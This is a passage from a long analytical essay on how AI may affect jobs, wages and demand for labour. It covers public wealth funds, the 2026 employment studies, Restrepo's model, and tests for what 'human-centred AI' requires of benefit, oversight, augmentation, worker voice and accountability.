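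These sums use today's share prices. If AI did half the country's work, its owners would presumably be much richer and the fund would be worth more. In principle this makes the fund a kind of insurance, since it would pay out most when capital gained at the expense of labour. But if competition from cheap open-weight models kept prices down, AI could take people's jobs without making AI companies very profitable. Customers would gain, but the fund might get little. Investing in firms that use AI, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

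Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. Hill answers such worries by saying that broad share indexes have risen over every period of five to ten years, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies was lower at the end of 2009 than at the end of 1999. A wealth fund can get through a bad decade if its payments are a bonus, but not if people need them for rent.

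Public ownership could also make the government less willing to regulate. Prospect notes that Norway still issues licences for oil and gas drilling in the Arctic, and Altman might be happy to give up 5% of his company in exchange for protection from regulation. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank, compares a government that owns such stakes to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Independent management would help, but the Hoover Institution points out that politicians argue even about Norway's fund, reputedly the best governed in the world.

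This conflict of interest matters more for superintelligence than for oil. The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI called for in November would probably reduce the value of AI companies, and therefore every citizen's dividend. Taxes on profits would create some of the same conflict, but a government that taxes every industry depends less on any one of them.

### Loss of purpose

Money would not replace everything people get from work. In a survey of 386 experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), many respondents worried about what the report calls a "work quake", in which people who lost both their economic security and their identity as workers might face a psychological crisis of irrelevance. Forty-five percent of the experts said people would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all once AI was much more advanced, while about half expected them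 to be somewhat to very resilient.

That is close to an even split, and it is opinion rather than evidence. The experts were considering AI's effects on the whole of life, and the loss of human agency worried them more than the loss of work did. Plenty of people already find purpose without a job, including many parents and pensioners. But pensioners usually stop work after a full career and at about the same age as their friends, which would not be true of a programmer whose skills lose their value at 45. One of the experts, Nigel Cameron, predicts that governments will keep lowering the retirement age to hold employment up. That would make the employment figures look healthy, but it would only benefit people who want to retire early.

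OpenAI's proposals on care would do more to give people a sense of purpose than its proposed wealth fund would. They include a "family benefit" that would treat looking after relatives as economically valuable and let people combine it with part-time work or study. But not everyone wants to be a carer, and former engineers would have to adapt a great deal if society offered them little else.

### Refusing to adapt

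People can also resist the change. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections on 3 November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly every one. The news outlet Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

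Opponents in these votes complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, not jobs. But like a factory closure, a data centre can harm one town while most of the benefits go elsewhere. In its April paper, OpenAI accepts part of the complaint and says that data centres should cover their own energy costs and bring local jobs and tax revenue.

Most British workers could not vote during Engels' pause, so they had little power to stop the new machines or claim a share of the profits. American workers can vote, and they may not put up with anything like 60 years of lagging wages. If the gains do not reach them, they can elect people who will tax AI companies more heavily or stop them from building. Slowing AI down in this way would also be a form of adjustment, but not the kind Altman meant.

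## Whether cheaper thinking leaves people with more work or less

People have always had more plans than means, Asirvatham and Mokski argue in *The Eternal Complement*, according to Wallstreetcn. Their examples are film directors, most of whom never get $200 million to make the film they have in mind, and game designers, many of whom spend their careers carrying out other people's ideas. If AI makes work cheaper, one person can attempt what used to take an organisation, so people will attempt more. This argument is the main reason to think that AI could do a great deal of work and still leave people with plenty to do.

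The amount of work can grow as workers become more productive. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives the example of software. Several generations of programming tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of people employed in software grew roughly 10,000-fold over the same period because the amount of code to write grew even faster. Narayanan uses this history to answer people who fear for their jobs because they assume that the amount of work is fixed and whatever AI does is lost to everyone else, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy.

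The amount of work does not always grow fast enough to make up for the labour saved. British farms produce far more food than they did in 1801 but employ a small fraction of the workers, because people can eat only so much. Whether an occupation grows or shrinks depends on how much time AI saves and on how much more people buy when the price falls.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into three layers. Deciding means finding out what customers need, writing a specification and planning the work. Executing means writing and debugging the code. Delivering means testing the program, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. He thinks AI is speeding up only execution, which was "maybe one-third" of the work to begin with.

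Suppose a program takes 100 hours to build, a third of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Coding falls from 33 hours to 3 and the total falls to 70, so engineers become 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as productive. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 67 hours would remain, so by Amdahl's law engineers would be at most 1.5 times as productive.

The economist Luis Garicano explains in DT Next's *Broken Doomsday* why it is hard to give one part of a job to a machine and keep the rest. AI can detect many diseases on a scan as well as the best doctors. But a family doctor still has to talk to the patient and carry out the treatment with nurses, and she can't do that well unless she understands the diagnosis herself. Garicano calls such jobs "messy" and advises young people to look for one.

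This argument's weakest assumption is that AI won't take over deciding and delivering. Agents already write and test code, and Anthropic says they make most of the decisions about the direction of its research. Narayanan replies that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results can be checked, which favours execution, and that deciding and delivering are arguably expanding. But that expansion could cancel the time AI saves. If deciding and delivering took 45% longer than before, perhaps because code written by AI needs more checking, the program would take 100 hours again, and the engineers would keep their jobs only because AI had saved them no time.

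### How much more people will buy

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. A 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 0.5% if ε is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if ε is 1.5.

Suppose AI makes workers *A* times as productive and the price of their product falls in step. Sales then grow *A*^ε-fold, while each unit takes only 1/*A* as much work. Multiplying the two gives the effect on jobs:

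New employment ÷ old employment = *A*^(ε − 1)

For the engineers, *A* is 1.43. Employment falls by about 16% if ε is 0.5 and rises by about 20% if ε is 1.5. If ε is exactly 1, the extra sales offset the time saved and employment does not change.

| What AI speeds up | Productivity | Employment if ε = 0.5 | Employment if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, tenfold | 1.43 times | −16% | +20% |
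| Execution tenfold, the other layers twofold | 2.73 times | −39% | +65% |
| All three layers, tenfold | 10 times | −68% | +216% |

If Narayanan is right about the layers, the number of jobs should not change dramatically in either direction. Otherwise, an occupation could lose two-thirds of its jobs or triple them, depending on demand, which is uncertain.

The calculation favours the optimists' case by assuming that prices fall in step with the time saved, which they rarely do. Wages may be only half of a firm's costs, with the rest going to rent, materials and computing. Cutting working time to 70% of its previous level then lowers the price only to 85%. Even if ε is 1.5, sales rise by just 28%, and employment falls by 11%. A firm that left its prices unchanged and kept the saving as profit would sell no more than before and need 30% fewer hours.

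Economists also worry about technology that is barely better than the workers it replaces. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo named this "so-so automation", a term mentioned in El Financiero's *La IA debe ampliar la economía, no dividirla*. A mediocre automated phone line can take a call-centre worker's job without making anything much cheaper, so it creates no extra demand. A very good AI system can therefore be safer for employment than a mediocre one.

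Nobody knows ε for most kinds of office work. Narayanan's software example would imply a value of about 2 if the tools had become 10,000 times better. That estimate of ε is probably too high, because computers also became cheap and spread into phones and cars over the same decades, which would have raised demand for software whatever programmers cost.

### Tellers, radiologists, translators and programmers

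The bank teller is the best known of Narayanan's four examples of occupations that survived automation. According to research by the economist James Bessen, as reported by El Financiero, cash machines cut the number of tellers in a typical American branch from about 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers kept growing for decades. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time advising customers.

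The optimists' favourite example, the growth in US bank teller jobs after cash machines arrived, held for about thirty years before the jobs declined. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of tellers fell from around 600,000 in the late 2000s to around 350,000 in 2023. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but online and mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch. Bessen found a similar rise and fall in cotton textiles, steel and cars. Cheaper production created jobs while many people still wanted more of the product, but destroyed jobs once most people had enough.

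Radiologists are a better example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Narayanan points out that radiology employment has grown since then, even though radiologists have taken up AI enthusiastically. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa (2025) reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. She also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, close to Narayanan's one-third. An ageing population would need more scans even without AI, so cheaper scan-reading can't explain all of the growth.

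According to Narayanan, machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. He suggests that there is no limit to how much people could translate. But translators have done worse than the stable total suggests. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American areas with heavier and lighter use of Google Translate, and estimated that about 28,000 more translating jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Headcounts also don't measure pay. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income, though people who had lost work may have been keener to answer.

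Narayanan distinguishes computer programmers, who mainly write code, from software developers, who also work out what to build and answer for the result. The fortunes of the two occupations began to diverge more than twenty years ago. Garicano reports that between May 2022 and May 2025 the number of American programmers fell by 30% and the number of developers rose by 10%. The United States started with about 130,000 programmers and 1.5 million developers, so it gained almost four developer jobs for every programmer job it lost. Some of this may be relabelling, since an employer can give the same person a new title, but the shift is what we would expect from the three layers.

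The data stop in May 2025, though, when coding agents had just begun to spread. Later reports are less precise. According to The Standard's *OpenAI economist avers AI does not replace human labour*, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told a European Central Bank forum that software jobs had not declined the way many people expected, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into layoffs that companies had blamed on AI, and Narayanan says every company they examined was under financial pressure for other reasons.

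### The 2026 employment studies

Total employment can grow while beginners lose work. In the earlier example of the 100-hour program, if ε is 1.5, cheaper software raises sales by 71%. If senior engineers do all the deciding and delivering and juniors do all the execution, then for every 100 hours the firm used to employ, senior engineers' hours rise from 67 to 114 and juniors' hours fall from 33 to 6. Total hours rise by 20%. Real firms don't divide the work so neatly, but if juniors do more of the execution, AI should affect them first.

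Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found signs of this in the United States. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. An exposed job is one with many tasks that AI could do or help with. They first described such a gap in 2025, using monthly records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. That study compared workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for a whole company would not look like an effect of AI.

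This design is strong, but a relative gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of the jobs have gone. Imagine 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten move from the first group to the second, there are 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others, a gap of 18%, and nobody is out of work. The paper's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement". In Garicano's figures, unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.2%, only a little above its 30-year average of 4.6%. That is consistent with many of them having found other work, though not necessarily work that uses their degree.

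Comparing workers within a firm also can't rule out other causes that affect particular jobs. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and had reason to hire fewer junior programmers afterwards, with or without AI.

The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), looked at hiring instead. It found that since late 2022, French employers' permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but it found no fall in total headcount. The two findings are compatible. If an occupation replaces a tenth of its workers each year and hiring drops by a fifth, headcount shrinks by only 2% in the first year, which is easy to miss. French law also makes it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so an employer who expects to need fewer people will probably cut hiring first.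 Hiring data can therefore reveal a change early, but not whether AI is already doing the work or employers merely expect it to.

Statistics Canada saw no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Young people in Canada were finding it harder to get hired, but their hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Anyone who looked only at exposed jobs would have seen youth hiring fall after ChatGPT appeared and might have blamed AI for a general slump. Still, the finding doesn't rule out a large effect in a few occupations or a small one in many.

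The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, since all are consistent with AI making it somewhat harder for young people to start in certain office jobs without noticeably reducing total employment. The American evidence for this is the strongest, and Canada's slump is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to AI. Older workers seem largely unaffected so far, but if senior engineers learn their work as juniors, hiring fewer juniors now could leave firms short of senior engineers later.

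Some young people may skip the junior stage. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski write that they began managing their own teams at OpenAI at 24, when they would normally have been taking meeting notes. They add that this is less impressive than it sounds, because AI now does the junior work. However, OpenAI can choose from some of the ablest 24-year-olds in the world. Most beginners learn to judge work by doing it badly for a while, and someone has to pay them while they learn.

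### When AI can do every task

So far, people have kept their jobs because AI could not do every part of them. Hanania, in *Stop Talking about AI Job Loss and Take Productivity Seriously*, thinks there will always be work, even if machines can do everything better and more cheaply than people.

The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Imagine that there are only two kinds of work, drafting contracts and giving lessons, and that an AI system running on one chip is better at both:

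| In one hour | Contracts | or lessons |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 2 |
| AI on one chip | 20 | 4 |

In the time it takes to give one lesson, the AI could draft five contracts, while the person could draft only half of one. If the person teaches for an hour, the AI is free for half an hour and can draft ten contracts. If the person spends that hour drafting a contract instead, the AI saves only three minutes. So it makes sense to employ the person as a teacher, even though the AI teaches twice as fast.

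In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcasters Benzell and Fradkin mention the common comparison of people living alongside superintelligent AI to ants living alongside people. Some argue that even if the gap were that wide, the AI would gain from trading with people, because its own time is worth something. On this argument, people's work would remain useful as long as chips were scarce.

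But the same example also shows the most an employer would pay the person. The AI could give the person's two lessons in half an hour, so if a chip costs $40 an hour to rent, no employer will pay the person more than $20 for them. If better software lets the chip give 40 lessons an hour instead of 4, and the rent stays the same, that limit drops to $2.

Whether $2 is a bad wage depends on prices. A contract originally cost $2 to produce, so an hour of teaching at $20 bought ten. If the software also becomes ten times better at drafting, a contract costs 20 cents, and the $2 wage still buys ten. If it improves only at teaching, $2 buys one contract, which is no more than the person could have drafted alone in that hour.

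People with work still need homes and food, which take land and energy that data centres also need. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith says his original post argued only that people might always have good jobs, though many readers took it as a promise. This could happen if, for example, a chip shortage or a restriction on data centres limited the amount of AI without limiting people. He sees a danger that AI will use so much land and energy that too little remains for people. He therefore favours some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Bernie Sanders wants.

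### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) goes beyond a two-task example to work out mathematically what happens to a whole economy as computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes it possible to discuss its effects rigorously.

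He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so the economy can keep growing only if the amount of this work or its value also grows without limit. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is valued by people, but the economy can grow without it. He suggests the arts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and adds that academic economics may be another.

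In the long run, AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose lessons are a bottleneck and only people teach. The number of lessons then stays fixed while the number of contracts keeps growing, and lessons become so valuable that it is profitable to move some chips to teaching. Once AI gives some of the lessons, the value of a lesson equals the cost of the computing needed to give one, which ties teachers' wages to the cost of computing. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because wages there are too low to justify using chips to automate it.

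If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output settles into a simple form:

Output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and *A* is the value of what a unit of computing power produces. Workers earn *A* × *H* in total, so their share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*). They get half of all income when *Q* equals *H*, and 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Their wages do not fall between those two points, but they stop growing, and almost all the extra income goes to whoever owns the computers.

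According to Restrepo, total wages would still be higher than before AI. Some workers could set up a zone without AI and go on producing exactly as they used to. In a competitive economy, they would stay out of that zone only if they could earn at least as much outside it, so workers as a group can't end up worse off than before.

That holds for the total but not for each person. Someone whose skill is scarce today earns extra for it, and loses that extra pay once AI can do the last of their tasks. If a shortage of computing power limits the pace of automation, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If chips are plentiful and automation depends on a software breakthrough instead, pay can collapse in one occupation as soon as the breakthrough arrives, while workers in the next one enjoy a temporary boom.

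Restrepo also accepts that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and rents would rise in any case. But workers who own no land might not share in that gain.

By his own figures, the end of this process could be a long way off. He puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, which makes all the world's computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain has, and the world's computing power doubled every year, it would take roughly 16 to 23 years to match eight billion people. But AI often needs far less computing power than that. A pocket calculator can replace a person who does sums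 without imitating a brain, and an AI system that drafts contracts may not have to imitate one either. The ceiling on wages could therefore apply to some occupations decades before others.

### Work that people want from people

Restrepo treats the human touch as something that makes a job expensive, but not impossible, to automate. He expects readers to object that some work needs a human, so he asks them to imagine a system that perfectly emulates the world's best therapists, knows the patient thoroughly and never gets tired. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, or would keep a sick child from the best medical treatment because a machine provided it.

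This argument is convincing where people want a result, such as getting well, but less so where the person doing the work is part of what the customer is buying. Any phone can beat the world chess champion, yet people still watch the championship, and a machine that ran a marathon in an hour would not spoil the race for spectators. Altman, quoted in Noahpinion, has predicted that people will find "new ways to be useful to each other, and new ways to compete". If customers insist on a person, no amount of computing power can do the job, so the ceiling on wages disappears.

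Even a modest preference of this kind would change Restrepo's result. Labour now gets about half of American income. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and people spend a tenth of their income on work that only people can do. That tenth would equal the whole of today's economy, so workers would earn about twice as much in total as they do now, even though their share of income had fallen from a half to a tenth. If the preference lasted, their wages would then grow with the economy.

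How many jobs this would provide depends on what people want from one another. Performance provides few, because millions can watch the same chess match or listen to the same singer. Companionship provides many more, because each hour spent with a lonely person takes an hour of someone else's time. Trust is somewhere in between. Garicano thinks the hardest jobs to automate will be those in which a particular person must take responsibility for the outcome. But a doctor might sign off a hundred AI diagnoses in the time she used to take to make ten, so requiring a person to take responsibility does not guarantee much work.

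People may also care less about human service than they expect to. Bank customers who liked their tellers still switched to banking on their phones when that was quicker. And demand for human service would have to come from people with money. If most income went to the owners of computers, many of the remaining jobs would be looking after those owners and their families, unless governments spread the income more widely.

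The ceiling on the teacher's wage also applies to the comparative advantage that Asirvatham and Mokski hope people will keep. But according to Wallstreetcn's summary of *The Eternal Complement*, they also think that people have a continuing duty to seek knowledge, and that different individuals and groups bring a creative variety that would be hard for machines to replace. The duty could give people something worthwhile to do, but nobody has to pay them for it. Variety is more promising for wages, provided that machines can't supply it, but this autumn's mathematical results make that harder to assume.

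In their essay, the amount of practical work depends on how much can be worked out by thought alone. In what they call a civilisation of width, nature is too complicated to understand that way, so a superintelligence might design experiments in an afternoon that take a century to carry out. In a civilisation of depth, better reasoning and simulation would make most of those experiments unnecessary. Even in a civilisation of width, robots might do the practical work, and Restrepo models robots as one more use of computing power.

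His title refers to a different loss. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, and Restrepo thinks that knowing this gives work part of its meaning. In his future economy, hardly anyone would notice if they stopped. A reader who commented on Hanania's post doubted that this would be new, since many people already do work that nobody strictly needs, and guessed that the average person would not notice if the share of essential work fell from 10% to 1%. That may be right if people could still feel needed by someone. Particular people would miss a carer or a music teacher even if the economy hardly depended on either, but clients might not miss an accountant they never meet.

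## What “human-centred” means when AI does much of the work

AI could leave people with jobs but little control over how they do them, or it could take their jobs and share the gains generously. Supporters of "human-centred" AI do not always say which they would prefer. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* quotes OpenAI's call for ideas to "keep people at the center of the transition to superintelligence". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU's law on AI, says that the law and related measures guarantee "human-centric AI". Phrases like these cover five requirements:

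- Benefit: the people a system affects are better off because of it.
- Oversight: a person can understand, correct or stop what the system does.
- Augmentation: the system makes people's skills more useful instead of making them unnecessary.
- Worker voice: the people who work with the system help decide how their employer uses it.
- Accountability: a named person answers for the result.

A system can meet one requirement and fail another. A driverless bus, for example, may give passengers better service but leave the driver with nothing to do.

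### Benefit and oversight

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The first is that AI should produce beneficial outcomes for people and the planet. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of the company's April paper, is more specific about who should gain. Its "efficiency dividends" would turn productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours, but would not help people the firm no longer employs. The proposed public wealth fund would pay everyone, but at today's share prices the payments would not be enough to live on.

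A benevolent AI that ran everything could meet the benefit requirement, so most definitions of human-centred AI also require oversight. Engineers long assumed that more automation meant less human control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores people. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejected this single scale and put automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control, because nobody could react in time. A piano gives the player a great deal of control with almost no automation.

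Shneiderman is right that high automation can leave people in control, but it does so only if judging the result is much easier than producing it. In his example of a camera, the photographer can see at once whether the picture came out well. The output of many AI systems is harder to judge. A minister who receives a 400-page budget from an AI system, for example, cannot see at once whether it is a good one.

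*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it, and they must stay aware of the temptation to trust it automatically. High-risk systems include those that employers use to recruit, monitor, promote or dismiss people.

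None of this applies yet. The EU had planned to apply the rules to workplace systems from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect only days before that deadline postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore install monitoring software in 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14.

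AI companies can also build some respect for human control into their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has listed human agency among its five values since 29 October 2026. It keeps models subject to human oversight and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. At work, though, instructions usually come from the employer, so a model could follow them and still leave staff with very little agency.

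### Augmentation

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have put too much effort into making machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Machines that imitate workers can replace them, and replaceable workers lose their bargaining power. They then depend on whoever owns the machines and cannot improve their position, which is why Brynjolfsson calls it a trap. If AI augments workers instead, the owners still need them, so workers can insist on a share of what they help create.

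Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is a poor route to progress. If robots had taken over every task that people did in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. Most of the improvement since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is well paid only if it is scarce as well as useful. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but American controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

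AI tools for aircraft mechanics could affect them in different ways, depending on the design. One tool might guide the repair so closely that an untrained person could do it, which would make the mechanic's training worthless. Another might suggest tests, handle paperwork and help with rare faults. It would extend what experienced mechanics can do, but also let beginners compete with them. A third might train mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

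Only the spacecraft tool is unambiguously pro-worker by their definition, because it helps people move into new kinds of expert work. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in occupational specialties that had not existed in 1940.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself. If a tool expands many people's abilities, he argues, those abilities become less scarce and therefore less valuable. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he points out that the same is true of education. People who could read did very well when few others could, and lost that advantage when everyone went to school, but nobody concludes that universal education is bad for workers.

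Acemoglu and colleagues' definition, which uses the market value of skills as its measure, leaves out teaching people to read. They do say that a technology can fail the definition and still be desirable, but this omission makes it an odd guide to what workers need. It is better to ask separately whether people can do more (augmentation) and whether they end up better off (benefit). Universal schooling clearly augments people, and it benefits most of them.

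Zvi objects to Altman's view on the grounds that AI may learn new kinds of work as quickly as people do. This objection is a harder problem for Brynjolfsson and for Acemoglu and colleagues. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that exceeds all human capabilities is a long way off and, like Narayanan, expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator for now.

### Worker voice and accountability

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has used "human-centred" mainly to describe how societies should manage changes in work. In 2019 its Global Commission on the Future of Work called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI, in which people make the final decisions affecting work. It also wanted workers and managers to negotiate how jobs are designed.

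OpenAI proposed something similar in its April paper. Employees would have a formal say in how their employer uses AI and, as The Decoder reports, would help choose where to use it first, such as in dangerous or repetitive tasks. OpenAI also says AI should not increase their workload, limit their autonomy or undercut fair pay.

"Formal input" could mean anything from a suggestion box to a veto. German works councils, which employees elect, have something close to a veto over technology that monitors staff, because the employer can't introduce it until the council agrees or an arbitration board decides. The EU's AI Act requires much less: employers will only have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

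Salvaggio objects that OpenAI takes strong workers' rights for granted even though AI threatens workers' security. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues that workers' organisations need resources to take part in the decisions companies and governments make. If Brynjolfsson is right, this is urgent, because workers will find it hardest to demand a say once their employer can do without them.

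Accountability is another of the OECD principles. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) argue that people and institutions should remain responsible for consequences however capable machines become. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists accountability as one reason people may remain essential in some jobs whose tasks AI can do.

Naming "the company" does not satisfy the requirement for a named person. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* describes a small team that added an AI system to its group chat. The system accepted instructions from everyone, and nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator. If such a system sent a customer's records to the wrong person, the team might struggle to tell who should have prevented it.

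### Four cases where the requirements conflict

In a hypothetical mine, robots do all the digging and the profits go to the residents of the nearest town. The residents benefit, and engineers in a control room can stop the machines. But the mine augments nobody's skills, because it has no miners. Sending people back underground just to augment their skills would be perverse. The miners themselves might have chosen to automate such dangerous work, in which case their own say would have led to a system that replaced them.

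"The Turing Trap" suggests that people could lose bargaining power when AI does their work. Miners can strike if the mine's owner breaks a promise, but residents who only receive payments from an automated mine have no work to withhold. They are much safer if they own the mine than if the payments depend on the owner's goodwill.

In the next case, an AI system listens to every call at a call centre and writes each sentence for the agent to say. The agents voted for the system because it makes the job less stressful, and their pay has not changed, so they benefit, at least for now. But the system resembles the tool for the kid with a screwdriver. If anyone who can read aloud could do the job, the employer has little reason to keep paying for experience, and future agents had no vote on the system.

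Much depends on whether call-centre agents can ignore the AI's prompts. In interviews with frontline workers for *AI and Job Quality*, Bell (2022) found agents whose employers had made clear that the prompts were suggestions, not commands. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point by comparing two phone-based tools. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners advice on their tasks and checks the results, while Amazon's Flex app monitors delivery drivers and can dismiss them. They guess that the tools use much the same technology and differ because the employers want different things from it.

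An AI assistant can also help workers learn. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents cited by Liu and colleagues, agents with two months' experience who used an AI assistant performed about as well as unaided agents with more than six. A call centre that wanted to augment its staff could check whether they also got better at working without the assistant.

Workers' agreement may also mean little if the alternative is unemployment. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-centre company in Colombia that uses AI to watch employees through cameras in their homes. The system flags them for eating at their desks or looking at a phone, and sends managers screenshots. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that reads workers' emotions, even if they agree to it, with limited exceptions.

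Suppose an AI agent writes 4,000 lines of code and a programmer approves them ten minutes later without reading them. Formally, a human has reviewed the code and a named person is responsible for it. At 400 lines an hour, careful reading would have taken her ten hours. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, the programmer takes the blame for a system she hardly controlled.

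The programmer can be in control without reading every line, though. Programmers rarely read the machine code compiled from their programs, and mathematicians can trust the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it all if they check that it proves the right statement. The programmer could decide what the software must do, design her own tests, and release the program in a way she can reverse. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought of, but this would still give her far more control than approving code she hasn't read. If her employer won't give her time even for that, the manager who set the schedule should answer for the result.

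Keeping a human in charge is hardest to defend when it harms patients. Suppose a hospital's AI system reads 10,000 scans and gets 300 wrong. A doctor reviews every result and corrects 50 of these mistakes, but wrongly overrules the AI on 150 other scans. The hospital now makes 400 mistakes, so 100 more patients get the wrong diagnosis than if it had relied on the AI alone. Researchers have found that some combinations of people and AI do perform worse than AI alone.

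The review would be hard to justify to those 100 patients. People may want to make some decisions themselves, such as what to put in a budget, even if they decide less well, but few patients want a less accurate diagnosis. The hospital could keep oversight without reviewing every scan, and Article 14 does not require a person to approve every result.

For example, the doctor could read 500 randomly chosen scans without seeing the AI's answers, and the hospital could check both sets of answers against the diagnoses confirmed by later tests. The AI would normally be wrong on about 15 of them. If it were wrong on 30, the head of radiology would have good reason to suspend it. Reading the scans would also maintain the doctor's skills, which she would need if the system failed. But patients whose scans were not in the sample would lose the chance of a doctor noticing the AI's mistake.

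### Whether the phrase forbids anything

If "human-centred" can mean five things, a company can always choose the meaning it already satisfies. The mine's owner could point to the residents' income, the call centre to its vote, the programmer's employer to her signature and the hospital to its reviewing doctor. Gans makes a related complaint about pro-worker AI, which he says ends in a list of unobjectionable policies. Everyone can support "human-centred AI", so the phrase may rule nothing out.

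The objection is fair to most uses of the phrase. It is much weaker if each requirement comes with a test that a deployment could fail:

| Requirement | What an inspector would do | The deployment fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Compare what people received after a year with what the operator promised them before launch | They received less, or the operator can withdraw the benefit whenever it likes |
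| Oversight | Plant a serious error without warning | The person on duty misses it, or cannot stop the system in time without a manager's permission |
| Augmentation | Compare experienced workers with untrained people using the same system, and test the workers without it | The untrained people do just as well, and the workers have not improved without it |
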